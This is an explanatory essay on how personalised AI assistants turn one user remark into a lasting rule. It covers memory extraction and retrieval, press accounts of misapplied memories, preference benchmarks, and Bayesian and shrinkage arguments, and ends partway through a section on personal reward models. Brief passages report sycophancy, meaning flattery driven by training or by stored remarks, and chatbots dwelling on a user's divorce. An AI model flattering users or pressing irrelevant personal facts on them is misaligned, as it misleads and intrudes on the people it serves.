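# Overfitting to single user feedback in personalised AI assistants

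## How one remark becomes a lasting instruction

A personalised AI assistant is a chatbot that keeps information about its user and draws on it in later conversations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot can all do this. Developers call this feature memory, and it saves users from repeating in every new chat that they are vegetarian or don't own a car. The assistant may also store a passing comment and use it in later conversations.

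Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to take a job in another city and gets fourteen bullet points back. She types "I hate these lists", and the assistant rewrites the answer as prose, which is what she wanted. Some weeks later she asks how to relight her boiler. The steps have to happen in order and she will be reading them as she works, but the assistant gives her three paragraphs of prose because it has treated her complaint about one reply as a rule for all replies.

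Her complaint is a remark, meaning a single reaction from one user, as praise, a correction or a thumbs-down would also be. The assistant treated it as evidence of a stable preference, a like or dislike that holds across occasions and would guide her later choices. Her four words are not enough to tell whether she has such a preference or was making a one-off correction, which applies only to the reply that prompted it.

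### Overfitting and its neighbours

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it so closely that it also captures that sample's random quirks, and so predicts new cases badly. For example, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten measurements, including their errors, and then swing wildly between them. An overfitted model usually has a small error on the old data and a large one on new data.

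One remark from one user is a sample of one, and many rules fit it perfectly. "Never use lists", "no lists when the question is personal", "no lists of fourteen items" and "no lists tonight" all account for the complaint about the job answer. The rules differ in scope, the range of tasks and occasions to which they apply the remark, but this affects the assistant's answers only when the boiler comes up. Overfitting to a remark means drawing a broader or firmer conclusion about the user than the remark supports. An assistant could get the scope right and still overfit by treating a passing mood as a certain preference. The term is borrowed from statistics, and although most assistants record the complaint as a sentence rather than fit an equation to it, the mistake has the same form.

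Over-personalisation, a broader fault than overfitting, is the use of information about the user where it does not help or makes the answer worse. Overfitting can cause it, but so can accurate information. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's account of the personalisation system in its Gemini assistant, describes a tendency the company calls "tunnel vision". A user who loves coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary centred on coffee shops. Another, with a marathon coming up, asks what socks to buy and hears only about running socks. The system has drawn no false conclusion about either person's tastes or plans.

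Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising the user when the facts or the quality of the work don't warrant it, also overlaps with overfitting. If a user snapped at a harsh comment on a draft and the assistant concluded that she always wants gentle treatment, that one remark would lead to months of flattery. But a model can also flatter a user it knows nothing about, because the people whose ratings shaped its training tended to reward agreeable replies. Jain, a researcher quoted in MIT LIDS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, says developers can personalise a model in many ways without making it overly agreeable.

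### How the complaint travels

A language model does not retain earlier chats. Kumari explains in *AI amnesia* (2026) that it generates an answer from the text available when a request arrives, which developers call its context, and that the application around the model has to supply anything from the past. For the boiler answer to go wrong, some software must have picked the complaint out of the old conversation, saved it, retrieved it weeks later and added it to the model's context.

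In extraction, a language model typically goes through the conversation and selects what looks worth keeping. Selection has become less strict. According to OpenAI's June 2026 post *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's first memory system, from 2024, depended on strong cues such as an explicit instruction to remember something. It might well not have saved a complaint about lists. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats and gathers what comes up naturally, without the user asking.

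The system then stores a short statement, perhaps "User dislikes bulleted lists". Short statements take little storage and are easy to reuse, but this one omits the question about the job, the fourteen bullets and the word "these". This is a recording error, because the system has stored the remark too broadly. Some of the loss follows from how developers sort such material. Anthropic's prompt for copying memories from another assistant into Claude, reproduced by Willison (2026), has a single category for "Preferences and corrections I've made to your behavior", so a correction to one reply can sit beside a lasting preference with nothing to tell them apart. The prompt also includes instructions to give the user's own words where possible and the date of each entry, which would help a later reader judge the scope. Google released its own import tool in March 2026 (Gaertner, 2026, *A Durable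 Synthesis of You*). Users can therefore carry an overly broad note from one company's assistant to another's.

When the boiler question arrives, the system has to find the relevant stored information. If there is little to search, it can load everything. An older version of Claude's memory, for example, kept one running summary of the user's chats and supplied it to every new conversation outside a project. Some systems have too much data to load at once. Venkatachary reports that a user's emails and photos often exceed Gemini 3's context of one million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", which selects and condenses the pieces that seem to fit the request. One of the techniques behind it, dense retrieval, converts texts into long rows of numbers so that texts with similar meanings are close together, then looks for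 the stored items nearest to the request.

A retrieval error occurs when an assistant retrieves a stored remark where it is irrelevant. Notes about style are harder to filter out than notes about topics. A search by topic can exclude a user's fondness for Thai food when they ask about boilers, but a note about lists seems relevant to almost any request because every reply has a format. Even a careful entry such as "prefers prose for personal advice" might be retrieved when the user asks for instructions.

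The note is now in the context beside the user's request, and the model has to reconcile the two. "User dislikes bulleted lists" doesn't record how often she complained or when. If the model follows the note even when the request plainly needs numbered steps, it makes an application error by giving the remark too much weight in the answer. This can happen even when the entry is true and the user supplied it on purpose. In Mint's *Is AI secretly taking notes on me?*, a columnist recalls giving Gemini a few harmless facts, including a love of Darjeeling tea. When the columnist asked one winter night about freezing feet, Gemini recommended soaking them in Darjeeling tea. The columnist used a heating pad instead and deleted the tea from the settings.

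The user sees only three paragraphs about a boiler, and any of the errors could have produced them. Fixing a recording error requires a narrower note, while fixing a retrieval error requires a better search and no change to the note. An application error may persist even when the note and the search are both sound. Memory systems can also overlook what users tell them. Venkatachary lists overlooked corrections among Gemini's known faults, as when a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Simply reducing the influence of stored remarks would make that fault worse.

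### Complaints from users

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former head of AI at Tesla, complained in a public post that memory seemed to distract language models. He wrote that a single question from two months earlier could keep coming back as though it were a deep interest of his. Blockchain News' *Claude Memory Management Explained* dates the post to 25 March 2026. A question is even weaker evidence of a user's preferences than a remark, because asking about a topic does not express a liking for it.

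The Wall Street Journal reported further cases in May 2026, in an article that the Hindustan Times also ran, under the title *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot that he and his wife had separated, so that it would leave her out of a travel plan. It then attributed both his crowded schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce. He says he told it that he had not been asking for its views on the divorce at every chance, and that it "wouldn't let go of it". He had also mentioned wanting to lose weight, and the chatbot raised this when he was looking for restaurants for an out-of-town trip, during which he did not plan to diet. Mike Taylor, a tech consultant in New Jersey, once mentioned being a British expat and later got a recommendation for a "proper pint", though he had moved to America for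 the dive bars.

In all of these cases the stored fact was true, but the chatbot brought it into unrelated conversations or, with Taylor, inferred a man's taste in bars from his nationality. The article also describes a hypothetical case in which a chatbot applies a fact to the wrong person. A parent asks about symptoms of ADHD in a child, and weeks later the chatbot's productivity advice assumes that the parent has attention difficulties. Google gives a similar hypothetical in Woodward (2026), *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*. Gemini sees hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assumes that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. More data would not have helped in that case, so repetition alone does not always separate real preferences from false ones.

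These people's situations all differ somewhat from that of the user who hated lists. Del Rosario and Taylor disclosed facts about their lives rather than reacting to a reply. Del Rosario's rebuke is the closest thing to a remark in the article. By his account, the chatbot had overemphasised the divorce and then gave too little weight to his rebuke.

The stories also don't show how common the problem is. Newspapers look for people with complaints, which makes the problem seem more common, but they miss users who don't notice it. In the article's example, a user mentions money worries once and later receives career advice tilted towards higher pay, with no sign of the reason, and so has nothing to report. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks that memory certainly steers results and that nobody really knows how much.

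### Changing the model itself

Storing a note changes the text the model receives but not the model itself. Feedback can also change a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. Developers can make these changes for one person or for everyone.

The personal version often involves a reward model, a second model that scores replies on how much people would like them. Developers train it on people's judgements of replies, often on which of two replies a person preferred. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

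To fit the score to one user, a developer could add a small set of weights that belongs to her alone. In the simplest version,

score for this user = general score + w · f

where f is a row of numbers describing the reply (how many bullets, how long, how blunt, which topic) and w holds a weight for each of those features. A thumbs-down on the job answer then moves the weights a small step against that reply: w becomes w − ηf, with η setting the size of the step. Every feature of the reply takes a share of the blame in proportion to its value in f. The user objected to bullets, but the same step also marks down long answers, frank answers and perhaps answers about careers. Here overfitting has its literal statistical meaning. It is also harder to undo, because the user has no sentence to find and delete.

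The LessWrong essay *Personalization requires data* argues that machine learning has failed to personalise chatbots because there is too little data. It adds that researchers have no validated way to grade the results, since whether a reply suits someone is intrinsically subjective. According to the essay, personalisation for most people is still just text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

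More commonly, developers pool feedback from many users to train the one model they all share. Woodward encourages people who see an over-personalised answer from Gemini to give it a thumbs-down, and OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. The complaint about lists is then one among a vast number, so it can hardly shift the model towards the preferences of the user who made it. If many users objected to lists in answers to personal questions and few objected to lists of steps, pooled training could even learn which lists to avoid, which her four-word complaint didn't specify. But if many raters share a bias, pooled training can spread it to every user, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in 2025.

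One complaint can take both routes, becoming a note in her own memory and a grain of training data for the next model.

### What the main assistants keep today

ChatGPT has the most sources to draw on. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (standing guidance written by the user), files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The newer version of its memory continually updates a broad summary of the user, in effect a user profile built from past conversations. The older version, a list of separate entries, is still available to some users. Users can correct the summary or select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT refer to an item less but doesn't delete the original source. ChatGPT may also show sources beneath a reply, and users can sometimes mark one as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details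 that memory still uses, and that the sources shown may not include every factor that shaped a reply.

According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, OpenAI's published test scores for the newer system show that recall of facts rose from 41.5 per cent in 2024 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and the score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4 to 71.3 per cent. OpenAI says memory should carry context forward, follow preferences and stay current. A system that banned lists for ever after one complaint could do well on the first two aims. The third covers information that has gone out of date, but not remarks that should never have been stored as preferences.

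Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves individual topics to memory during a conversation, both unprompted and on request. Memory is on by default for individual users. Claude saves communication preferences, including a dislike of lists, but leaves out sensitive matters such as health or religion unless the user opts in. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. Each project (a workspace for related chats) has a separate memory, which roughly confines remarks to the project where they were made. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory. Here’s how to use it* advises that someone who has spent an hour arranging catering can delete the chat afterwards so that Claude doesn't keep bringing it up. Under the older system, this also removed the information from memory. Users may not expect that the memory entry now remains until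 they delete it separately.

Gemini keeps details and preferences from past chats, and users can save standing requests such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini determines for each prompt whether custom instructions, past chats or information from connected apps could help with the answer. The user can switch personalisation off for a single chat or regenerate a reply without it, which is a quick way to check whether an old remark caused a strange answer. Microsoft told the Journal that Copilot users can update or delete specific memories or turn the feature off.

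In these pages, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give no rule for how often a user must voice a dislike before it counts, or for telling a dislike of one reply from a dislike of all such replies. OpenAI's examples suggest that one mention may be enough. In *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, if a user once said that they like Thai food, the assistant may take this into account the next time they ask about lunch.

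### Four views of how much a remark should count

Some people think the assistant should act on a remark at once, because users should not have to repeat themselves and can object if the assistant goes too far. Others think it should wait until the preference recurs, because a single reaction depends too much on chance to support a rule. Some would focus instead on working out what the remark meant from its wording, the task and the reply that provoked it. Others would let the user decide what the assistant keeps.

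Much of the disagreement is about facts. Acting on a complaint at once makes sense if most complaints reflect stable preferences and a wrong guess is easy to reverse. Waiting makes sense if most do not and users will tolerate repeating themselves. Interpreting a remark depends on whether a model can tell from a single exchange how broadly the user meant it, or only makes a more plausible guess. Leaving the decision to users works only if they look at what the assistant has stored, and the Journal reports that many never check the settings.

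## The case for acting on a remark at once

A user who types "I hate these lists" tells the assistant something it had no other way of learning. Until then, it was guessing her preferences from other people's. Those who favour acting at once think her statement should override that guess. They add that repeating oneself is tiresome, and that some remarks, such as one about an allergy, can't safely wait for a second mention.

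### The user's word against the average

An assistant that overrules a user's plain statement needs better evidence than that statement, even though people can be wrong about their own tastes. Someone may ask for blunt criticism and then hate getting it, but early on the assistant has only a general idea of what users tend to like.

That general idea serves many people badly, according to Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper that reports no experiments of its own. When people disagree, pooled training tends to favour the larger group. In Gârbacea's example, 60 per cent of raters want direct answers and 40 per cent want careful caveats, so training favours directness and the 40 per cent get a model that doesn't suit them. The more preferences are involved, the more people are mismatched on at least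 one. If people split 60–40 on three unrelated matters, such as formality, length and bluntness, only about 22 per cent (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) are in the majority on all three.

This makes the average a poor guide to any one user, which is a reason to listen to her. But it doesn't show how far the assistant should move from the average in response to a four-word remark.

Gârbacea considers the objection that preferences shift with mood, context and framing, so a system that adapts to them may amplify noise. Gârbacea replies that communication style, expertise and fields of interest are fairly stable, while urgency, risk tolerance and the amount of information wanted depend on the occasion. A good system would therefore adapt at several speeds. It would use the current exchange to shape the current reply, the whole session to identify a temporary goal, and only long-term learning to identify lasting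 traits. It could also ask when it is unsure of a preference. This argument supports reacting quickly to a remark without assuming that every remark is permanent, so the assistant would rewrite the job answer immediately but revise its picture of the user slowly.

Gârbacea's sorting of preferences is less convincing than the principle behind it. Elsewhere in the paper, Gârbacea says that a user's taste for formality may change with urgency or emotional state, and formality is surely part of communication style. Gârbacea gives no measurements of how long any of these preferences last. Gârbacea also lists format as clearly appropriate to personalise, because it mainly affects the user. That rule would have allowed the assistant to write the boiler instructions as prose.

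### What forgetting costs

Developers have promoted memory largely as a way to save users from repeating themselves. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) said that it "saves you from having to repeat information". In one example, a parent mentions that her toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. By June 2026, OpenAI described the first aim of memory as "You tell ChatGPT something once, and it remembers". If a user says they are vegetarian, ChatGPT should act on that "going forward". Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* offers "less re-explaining" and describes a user who corrects a company's old name in one file and finds it right in every later conversation.

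Some of the marketing goes further. Gaertner quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who wrote in April 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". An assistant needs only a record of what someone said to spare them from typing "I'm vegetarian" again, but it has to draw conclusions to know who they are, and it can draw too many. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) also points out that not everyone wants a chatbot with persistent memory.

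The companies offer no figures on how much repetition bothers people. *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions*, a master's thesis at Leiden University (Danisan, 2026), provides some evidence from interviews with 12 frequent chatbot users in July and August 2025. Eight used ChatGPT and four used Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Eleven said the chatbot had forgotten something they had told it at least once, and ten said this annoyed or frustrated them. One had told it that they were introverted and wanted help approaching people, but it advised them as if they liked going out a lot. Another had been driving car B in a small crash, but the chatbot kept writing letters in defence of car A.

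Six of the 12 reacted more strongly when the forgotten detail was personal. One compared the feeling to having a sister forget their birthday. Three said they shared less as a result, while two said they were as open as before or more so. One of those two described only a slight disappointment that lasted perhaps a millisecond.

Danisan recruited people, partly through Reddit forums, who could recall a memorable case of an assistant forgetting something, so the interviews can't show how common the annoyance is. Most of them concern facts or role-play plots rather than reactions to a reply. The closest match to the complaint about lists is a user who had told ChatGPT how it could talk to them and then had to tell it again. Some lapses seem to have happened within a single conversation, where a lasting memory might not have helped. Still, the interviews suggest that having to repeat an instruction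 is more than a trivial annoyance, since some people felt as if they were talking to someone who had not been listening.

### Remarks that can't wait

Forgetting an allergy can make someone ill. A little arithmetic shows why such a remark should count the first time, even if the assistant isn't sure what the user meant. Let p be the probability that the remark applies to the request at hand, M the cost of ignoring it when it does apply, and W the cost of following it when it doesn't. The assistant should follow the remark if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as

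p > W / (M + W)

Suppose that giving nuts to someone with an allergy is a thousand times worse than needlessly leaving them out of a recipe. Then the assistant should leave them out whenever the probability that the user is allergic is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. If an unwanted list and unwanted prose are equally irritating, the assistant should switch from lists to prose only when the probability that the user prefers prose is above 50 per cent, and it is far from obvious that one complaint about a list raises it that far.

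Other remarks need to take effect at once for different reasons. A user who says which name she goes by knows best, and she would rightly be annoyed to hear the wrong one again. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to follow instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again". An assistant that waited for the user to repeat this would have to mention Stan to prompt the repetition.

Allergies are a common example of what memory is for. Fortune (2024) used an avocado allergy to explain the feature when OpenAI first tested it. But OpenAI said in its announcement of that test that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless a user explicitly asked. Claude has a similar default, and Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of what users can have it remember by changing the setting. The companies are cautious for privacy reasons, but as a result an assistant may forget an allergy that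 a user mentions in passing and remember her remark about lists.

### What a complaint tells the model

A user may also notice faults that the model would miss. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) by planting errors in good answers. They took 500 difficult questions, including programming, maths and logic problems, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then damaged each answer in four separate ways: it reversed cause and effect, deleted an essential detail, swapped in a wrong name or inverted a condition. One deletion turned a command to remove inactive accounts from a database into one that removed every account.

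A model then revised each of the 2,000 damaged answers twice, once with a simulated user comment that explained the fix and once with no comment. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. The researchers ran the same comparison on 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

| Model revising the answer | Source of the fault | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
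|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real conversations | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (a much smaller model) | Planted | 42.7% or 49.2% | 77.9% or 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Real conversations | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helps Qwen3-8B on planted faults by a similar margin in both sets of figures the paper gives. Even telling Gemini only that its answer was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised its rate from 86.3 to 89.7 per cent.

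The paper's title is a rather stronger claim than this. Gemini repaired most of the planted faults without feedback, so users' comments added something only in the minority of cases where it had not. Even in those cases, other models often failed to detect the improvement. The judge preferred the revision made with feedback 54.6 per cent of the time when only that revision had fixed a planted fault in Gemini's answers, and just 34 per cent of the time in the real conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that feedback contains information absent from the model's own parameters. The figures for real conversations need some caution, because the automatic check for repairs agreed only weakly with human annotators there (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for planted faults.

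This evidence concerns errors in answers, not personal taste. The researchers kept only feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which was 47.9 per cent of what they had found. Their example of feedback to exclude is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. They would probably have excluded the complaint about lists too. The same reasoning could apply to taste, since an assistant can't learn that a user is vegan by rereading its recipe, but the experiment didn't test that. It also measured only repairs to the current answer, not effects on later conversations.

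### A test of following preferences

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, built PrefEval, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) that measures whether a model follows the preferences a user has expressed. For example, a user mentions disliking jazz and later asks for ideas for a trip to New Orleans, where jazz is a popular attraction. The researchers wrote 1,000 such pairs of preferences and questions, and expressed each preference in three ways: as a plain sentence, through a choice between options, and as an aside in a longer chat. They put up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question.

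When ten turns of conversation separated the preference from the question, most models followed it less than 10 per cent of the time. On restaurant questions at that distance, adding a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 7 to 91 per cent, so the model evidently had the information but didn't use it without the reminder. These scores are for models from 2024 and are weak evidence about current ones, but supporters of acting at once worry about this same failure, in which a user states a preference plainly and the assistant carries on as if she hadn't.

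Researchers still test memory systems on PrefEval, as *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) shows, but the benchmark can't detect when an assistant applies preferences where they are irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues wrote every question so that a generic answer would probably violate the preference. The preference is therefore always relevant, and an assistant that forced every stored preference into every answer would lose no marks for doing so. In the multiple-choice version, exactly one of the four options fits the preference, and that option is always the correct answer.

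The scoring rules also miss some overfitting, because they count an invented preference as an error only if the answer also goes against the user's real preference. If a model concludes from the remark about jazz that the user dislikes all live music, and recommends museums and restaurants instead, it has overfitted but would still pass. PrefEval also treats each stated preference as lasting, so it cannot show that a remark was a one-off correction.

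Other tests have the same limit. *PrefDisco* (2025), a benchmark of personalised reasoning, states that it covers only beneficial personalisation, not over-personalisation or sycophancy. OpenAI illustrates its own preference test with a vegetarian who asks for meal ideas, and following the preference is again the right answer. The rise in ChatGPT's score between 2024 and 2026 may therefore be little evidence of whether it overuses preferences. *PairPref* (2026) instead tests each preference and request in two situations, only one of which calls for the preference.

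### Obeying, remembering and applying everywhere

In response to the complaint about lists, the assistant rewrote the job answer, stored a note, and weeks later wrote the boiler instructions in prose. The case for acting at once supports some of these actions much more strongly than others.

There is almost no good argument against rewriting the answer at once. The user was reading it, disliked its form and said so. She could see the new version within seconds, and if the assistant had misunderstood her, she could have corrected it in one more message. The main exception is when following a remark would make an answer false or dangerous. Gârbacea holds that factual accuracy and safety-critical information should stay the same whatever the user prefers.

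There is also a decent case for storing the complaint, because otherwise she may have to repeat it tomorrow. An assistant can keep a remark without using it every time. OpenAI says that ChatGPT looks for personal context when it is likely to improve a response, and that users can confine some memories to one project. But her authority is weaker here. "I'm vegetarian" describes a lasting trait, and the word "again" in the request about Stan covers later conversations. "I hate these lists" neither describes a lasting trait nor refers to later conversations, so the clear cases for memory don't show that her remark should be stored as a general rule.

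When she asks about the boiler, the argument from authority now favours numbered steps. Her request for instructions she can follow as she works is also a plain statement from the user, and a more recent one. The assistant is guessing that she would want them in prose. The argument from repetition now favours numbered steps too, because without them she has to explain that she does want them, perhaps every time she asks how to do something. Even an allergy has limits of this kind. A gluten allergy should affect every meal plan the user asks for, but it is no reason to leave wheat out of her essay on Roman farming.

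## The case for waiting until a preference is repeated

People who favour waiting accept that the assistant should rewrite the job answer as soon as the user complains, but they object to carrying the complaint into later conversations because of one reaction. People react differently to the same thing on different days, so a second complaint, on another day and about another reply, would be much better evidence of a lasting preference. Statisticians have long worked on such problems, so the case for waiting has more mathematics behind it than the other views, though few of the supporting experiments concern a single remark.

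### How noisy reactions are

Researchers who build recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products, have asked the same people to rate the same films more than once. The root-mean-square error between their ratings (the square root of the average squared difference) ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 points. An error of 0.56 would result if 31 per cent of ratings changed by one point and the rest stayed the same, while 0.82 would require about two thirds to change by one point.

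Recommender systems predict ratings with less error for people who rate more consistently. Inconsistency also limits how accurate any system can be. If a system matched someone's past ratings more closely than she could herself, it would be reproducing the random variation in her ratings along with her taste.

An obvious remedy is to ask again. Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had users re-rate items, used the new ratings to clean up the old ones, and found that recommendations became much more accurate. Re-rating everything was impractical, so they also measured the gain from re-rating only some items. An assistant can get a second reaction without asking, as long as it keeps writing lists for the user to react to.

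Film ratings differ from complaints about an assistant's replies in ways that could matter. People rate films when asked, but a complaint comes unprompted from a user who is annoyed. That may make it noisier than a rating, or it may be more reliable because the user took the trouble to type it. Rating a film twice also tests a reaction to the same film, whereas the boiler instructions and the job answer are different replies, so even a perfectly consistent user might dislike a list in one and want a list in the other.

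### One complaint in numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much a second complaint adds. Suppose 20 per cent of users have a stable dislike of lists. These users complain about any given list with probability 0.6, and other users complain with probability 0.1, perhaps because the list is too long or they are having a bad day. The prior, or the probability before a complaint that a user has the dislike, is 0.2. The posterior is this probability updated for her complaint.

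If 100 users each see one list, 12 of the 20 who dislike lists will complain, and so will 8 of the other 80. The posterior after one complaint is therefore

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60

Two in five of the people who complain have nothing against lists in general. If the same user complains about another list on a second occasion, 0.60 becomes the new prior, and the posterior is

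(0.60 × 0.6) / (0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90

Now suppose that she complains once and then gets two more lists without complaining. The probability of no complaint is 0.4 for a user with the dislike and 0.9 for one without it, so the posterior is

(0.60 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.60 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.40 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.096 / 0.420 ≈ 0.23

That is almost back to the 20 per cent the assistant started with.

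These calculations assume that, whether or not a user has the dislike, her reaction to one list doesn't affect the chance of her complaining about the next. Two complaints in one conversation break this assumption, because the same bad mood may cause both. Suppose a user with no stable dislike who has complained once has a 0.5 chance of complaining again that evening, instead of 0.1. The second complaint then raises the probability of a stable dislike only from 0.60 to 0.64 (0.36 / 0.56). A system that waits for repetition should therefore count the separate occasions on which a user complains rather than the number of messages.

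Silence is also weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. She may say nothing because she thinks the assistant has already recorded her complaint, because she has given up, or because she worries about what it will do with another remark. Her silence is also evidence about lists only if she has seen one. If the assistant switches to prose after the first complaint, a hundred replies without another complaint don't show whether she would have minded a list. An assistant that acts at once may therefore never find out that it was wrong, while waiting lets it keep gathering evidence but causes some irritation.

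The results depend heavily on the starting numbers. If users without the dislike complained about 30 per cent of lists, the posterior after one complaint would be 0.33. If instead only 5 per cent of users had the dislike, the posterior would be 0.24. A developer could easily count complaints, but would have to follow the same users over time to learn how many came from people with a stable dislike.

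### When the probability is high enough

The rule that justified leaving nuts out of a recipe on weak evidence also applies to lists. The assistant should act on a preference when its probability is above harm / (benefit + harm), where benefit is the gain from a right guess and harm is the loss from a wrong one. If the two are equal, the threshold is 0.5. The probability after one complaint is 0.60, so with these invented numbers the assistant should switch to prose at once for ordinary questions. Waiting is better only if complaints are weaker evidence than assumed here or a wrong guess does more harm.

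The boiler example involves greater harm. Suppose that prose instructions harm a user who wants steps four times as much as they help one who really dislikes lists. The threshold is then 0.8.

| Evidence | Probability of a stable dislike | Ordinary question (threshold 0.5) | Boiler instructions (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint yet | 0.20 | List | List |
| One complaint | 0.60 | Prose | List |
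| One complaint, then two lists without one | 0.23 | List | List |
| Two complaints on separate occasions | 0.90 | Prose | Prose |

Allergies need a much lower threshold, but perhaps not as low as 0.1 per cent. That figure comes from treating a missed allergy as a thousand times worse than a needless omission. Nut allergies are more common than that, so an assistant using that threshold would leave nuts out of everyone's recipes. But most people with an allergy read the ingredients. If they would spot the nuts 95 per cent of the time, the expected harm of missing an allergy falls from 1,000 to 50 times that of a needless omission, and the threshold rises to 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

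Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of users have a nut allergy. A user with the allergy has a 0.3 chance of remarking vaguely that nuts don't agree with them, and any other user has a 0.01 chance. After one such remark, the probability of an allergy is 0.003 / (0.003 + 0.0099), or about 0.23. The probability was also 0.23 for the user who complained about one list and then accepted two others. The assistant should keep writing lists for that user, but it should leave out nuts for the user who made the remark about them.

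A remark rarely shows how large the benefit or harm of acting on it would be. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that a choice between two replies shows the direction of a preference but not its strength. They estimate strength from how fast a person chose, since quick choices often reflect strong preferences. But some people read slowly and some texts are hard, so their method compares response times only within similar groups, such as the choices of one person. On artificial data with simulated response times, it matched the standard method with 61 to 83 per cent as much data. The word "hate" also suggests a strong preference, but people also differ in how readily they use it, so an assistant would have to compare it with how that user normally talks.

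### Shrinkage

Our user has seen one list and complained about it, so her complaint rate so far is 100 per cent. Nobody should expect her to complain about every list from now on. With the invented numbers, the chance that she will complain about the next one is

0.60 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.40

The calculation has moved her rate from 100 per cent most of the way to the 20 per cent average for all users. Statisticians use the term shrinkage for moving an estimate based on little data towards what is known about people in general.

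For ratings, a common form is

estimate = (n × her average + k × everyone's average) / (n + k)

where n is the number of ratings she has given. The constant k is large when one person's ratings vary a lot from day to day, and small when people differ a lot from each other. (Precisely, it is the variance of the noise divided by the variance between people.) Say k is 4, and she gives a list 1 out of 5 when the average user gives lists 4. After that one rating, the estimate is 3.4. After ten ratings of 1, it is about 1.9. The system therefore never needs a rule that says "wait for three complaints". Each rating counts from the start, but a single one counts for little.

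Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995) argued in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* that someone without decisive first-hand knowledge does well to choose what like-minded people in a similar situation have chosen. An assistant also has little first-hand knowledge of a new user, so it could shrink its estimate of her preferences towards the average for similar users rather than the average for all users, if it could identify them.

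### Shrinkage inside a reward model

Developers can build the same caution into a personal reward model. Most start from the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one reply to the other:

P(prose preferred to list) = σ(r(prose) − r(list)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. To make the model personal, the developer adds a user variable z, a row of numbers that represents how this user differs from others, and lets the score depend on it:

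P(prose preferred to list, for this user) = σ(r(prose, z) − r(list, z))

The system doesn't observe z, so it has to infer it from the user's choices. It starts from a prior, usually a bell curve centred on zero, and training then maximises

log-probability of her choices − β × (distance of the posterior for z from the prior)

The distance is a standard measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and β sets its weight. In the simplest case, where z is one number with a fixed spread, the distance is half the square of z's average.

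Suppose the average user is indifferent between prose and lists, and one user has chosen prose once. Let z be the amount by which her scores favour prose. Without the penalty, a larger z always fits her choice better, so the best value is infinite and the model predicts with certainty that she will always prefer prose. With the penalty and β = 1, and treating z as a single value, the best value is about 0.40, which gives a 60 per cent chance that she prefers prose next time. After ten choices of prose and none of lists, z rises to about 1.63 and the chance to 84 per cent.

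In 2024, Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which applies this idea to language models. An encoder network maps a user's past choices to a posterior for z, and a decoder network scores a reply given the prompt and z.

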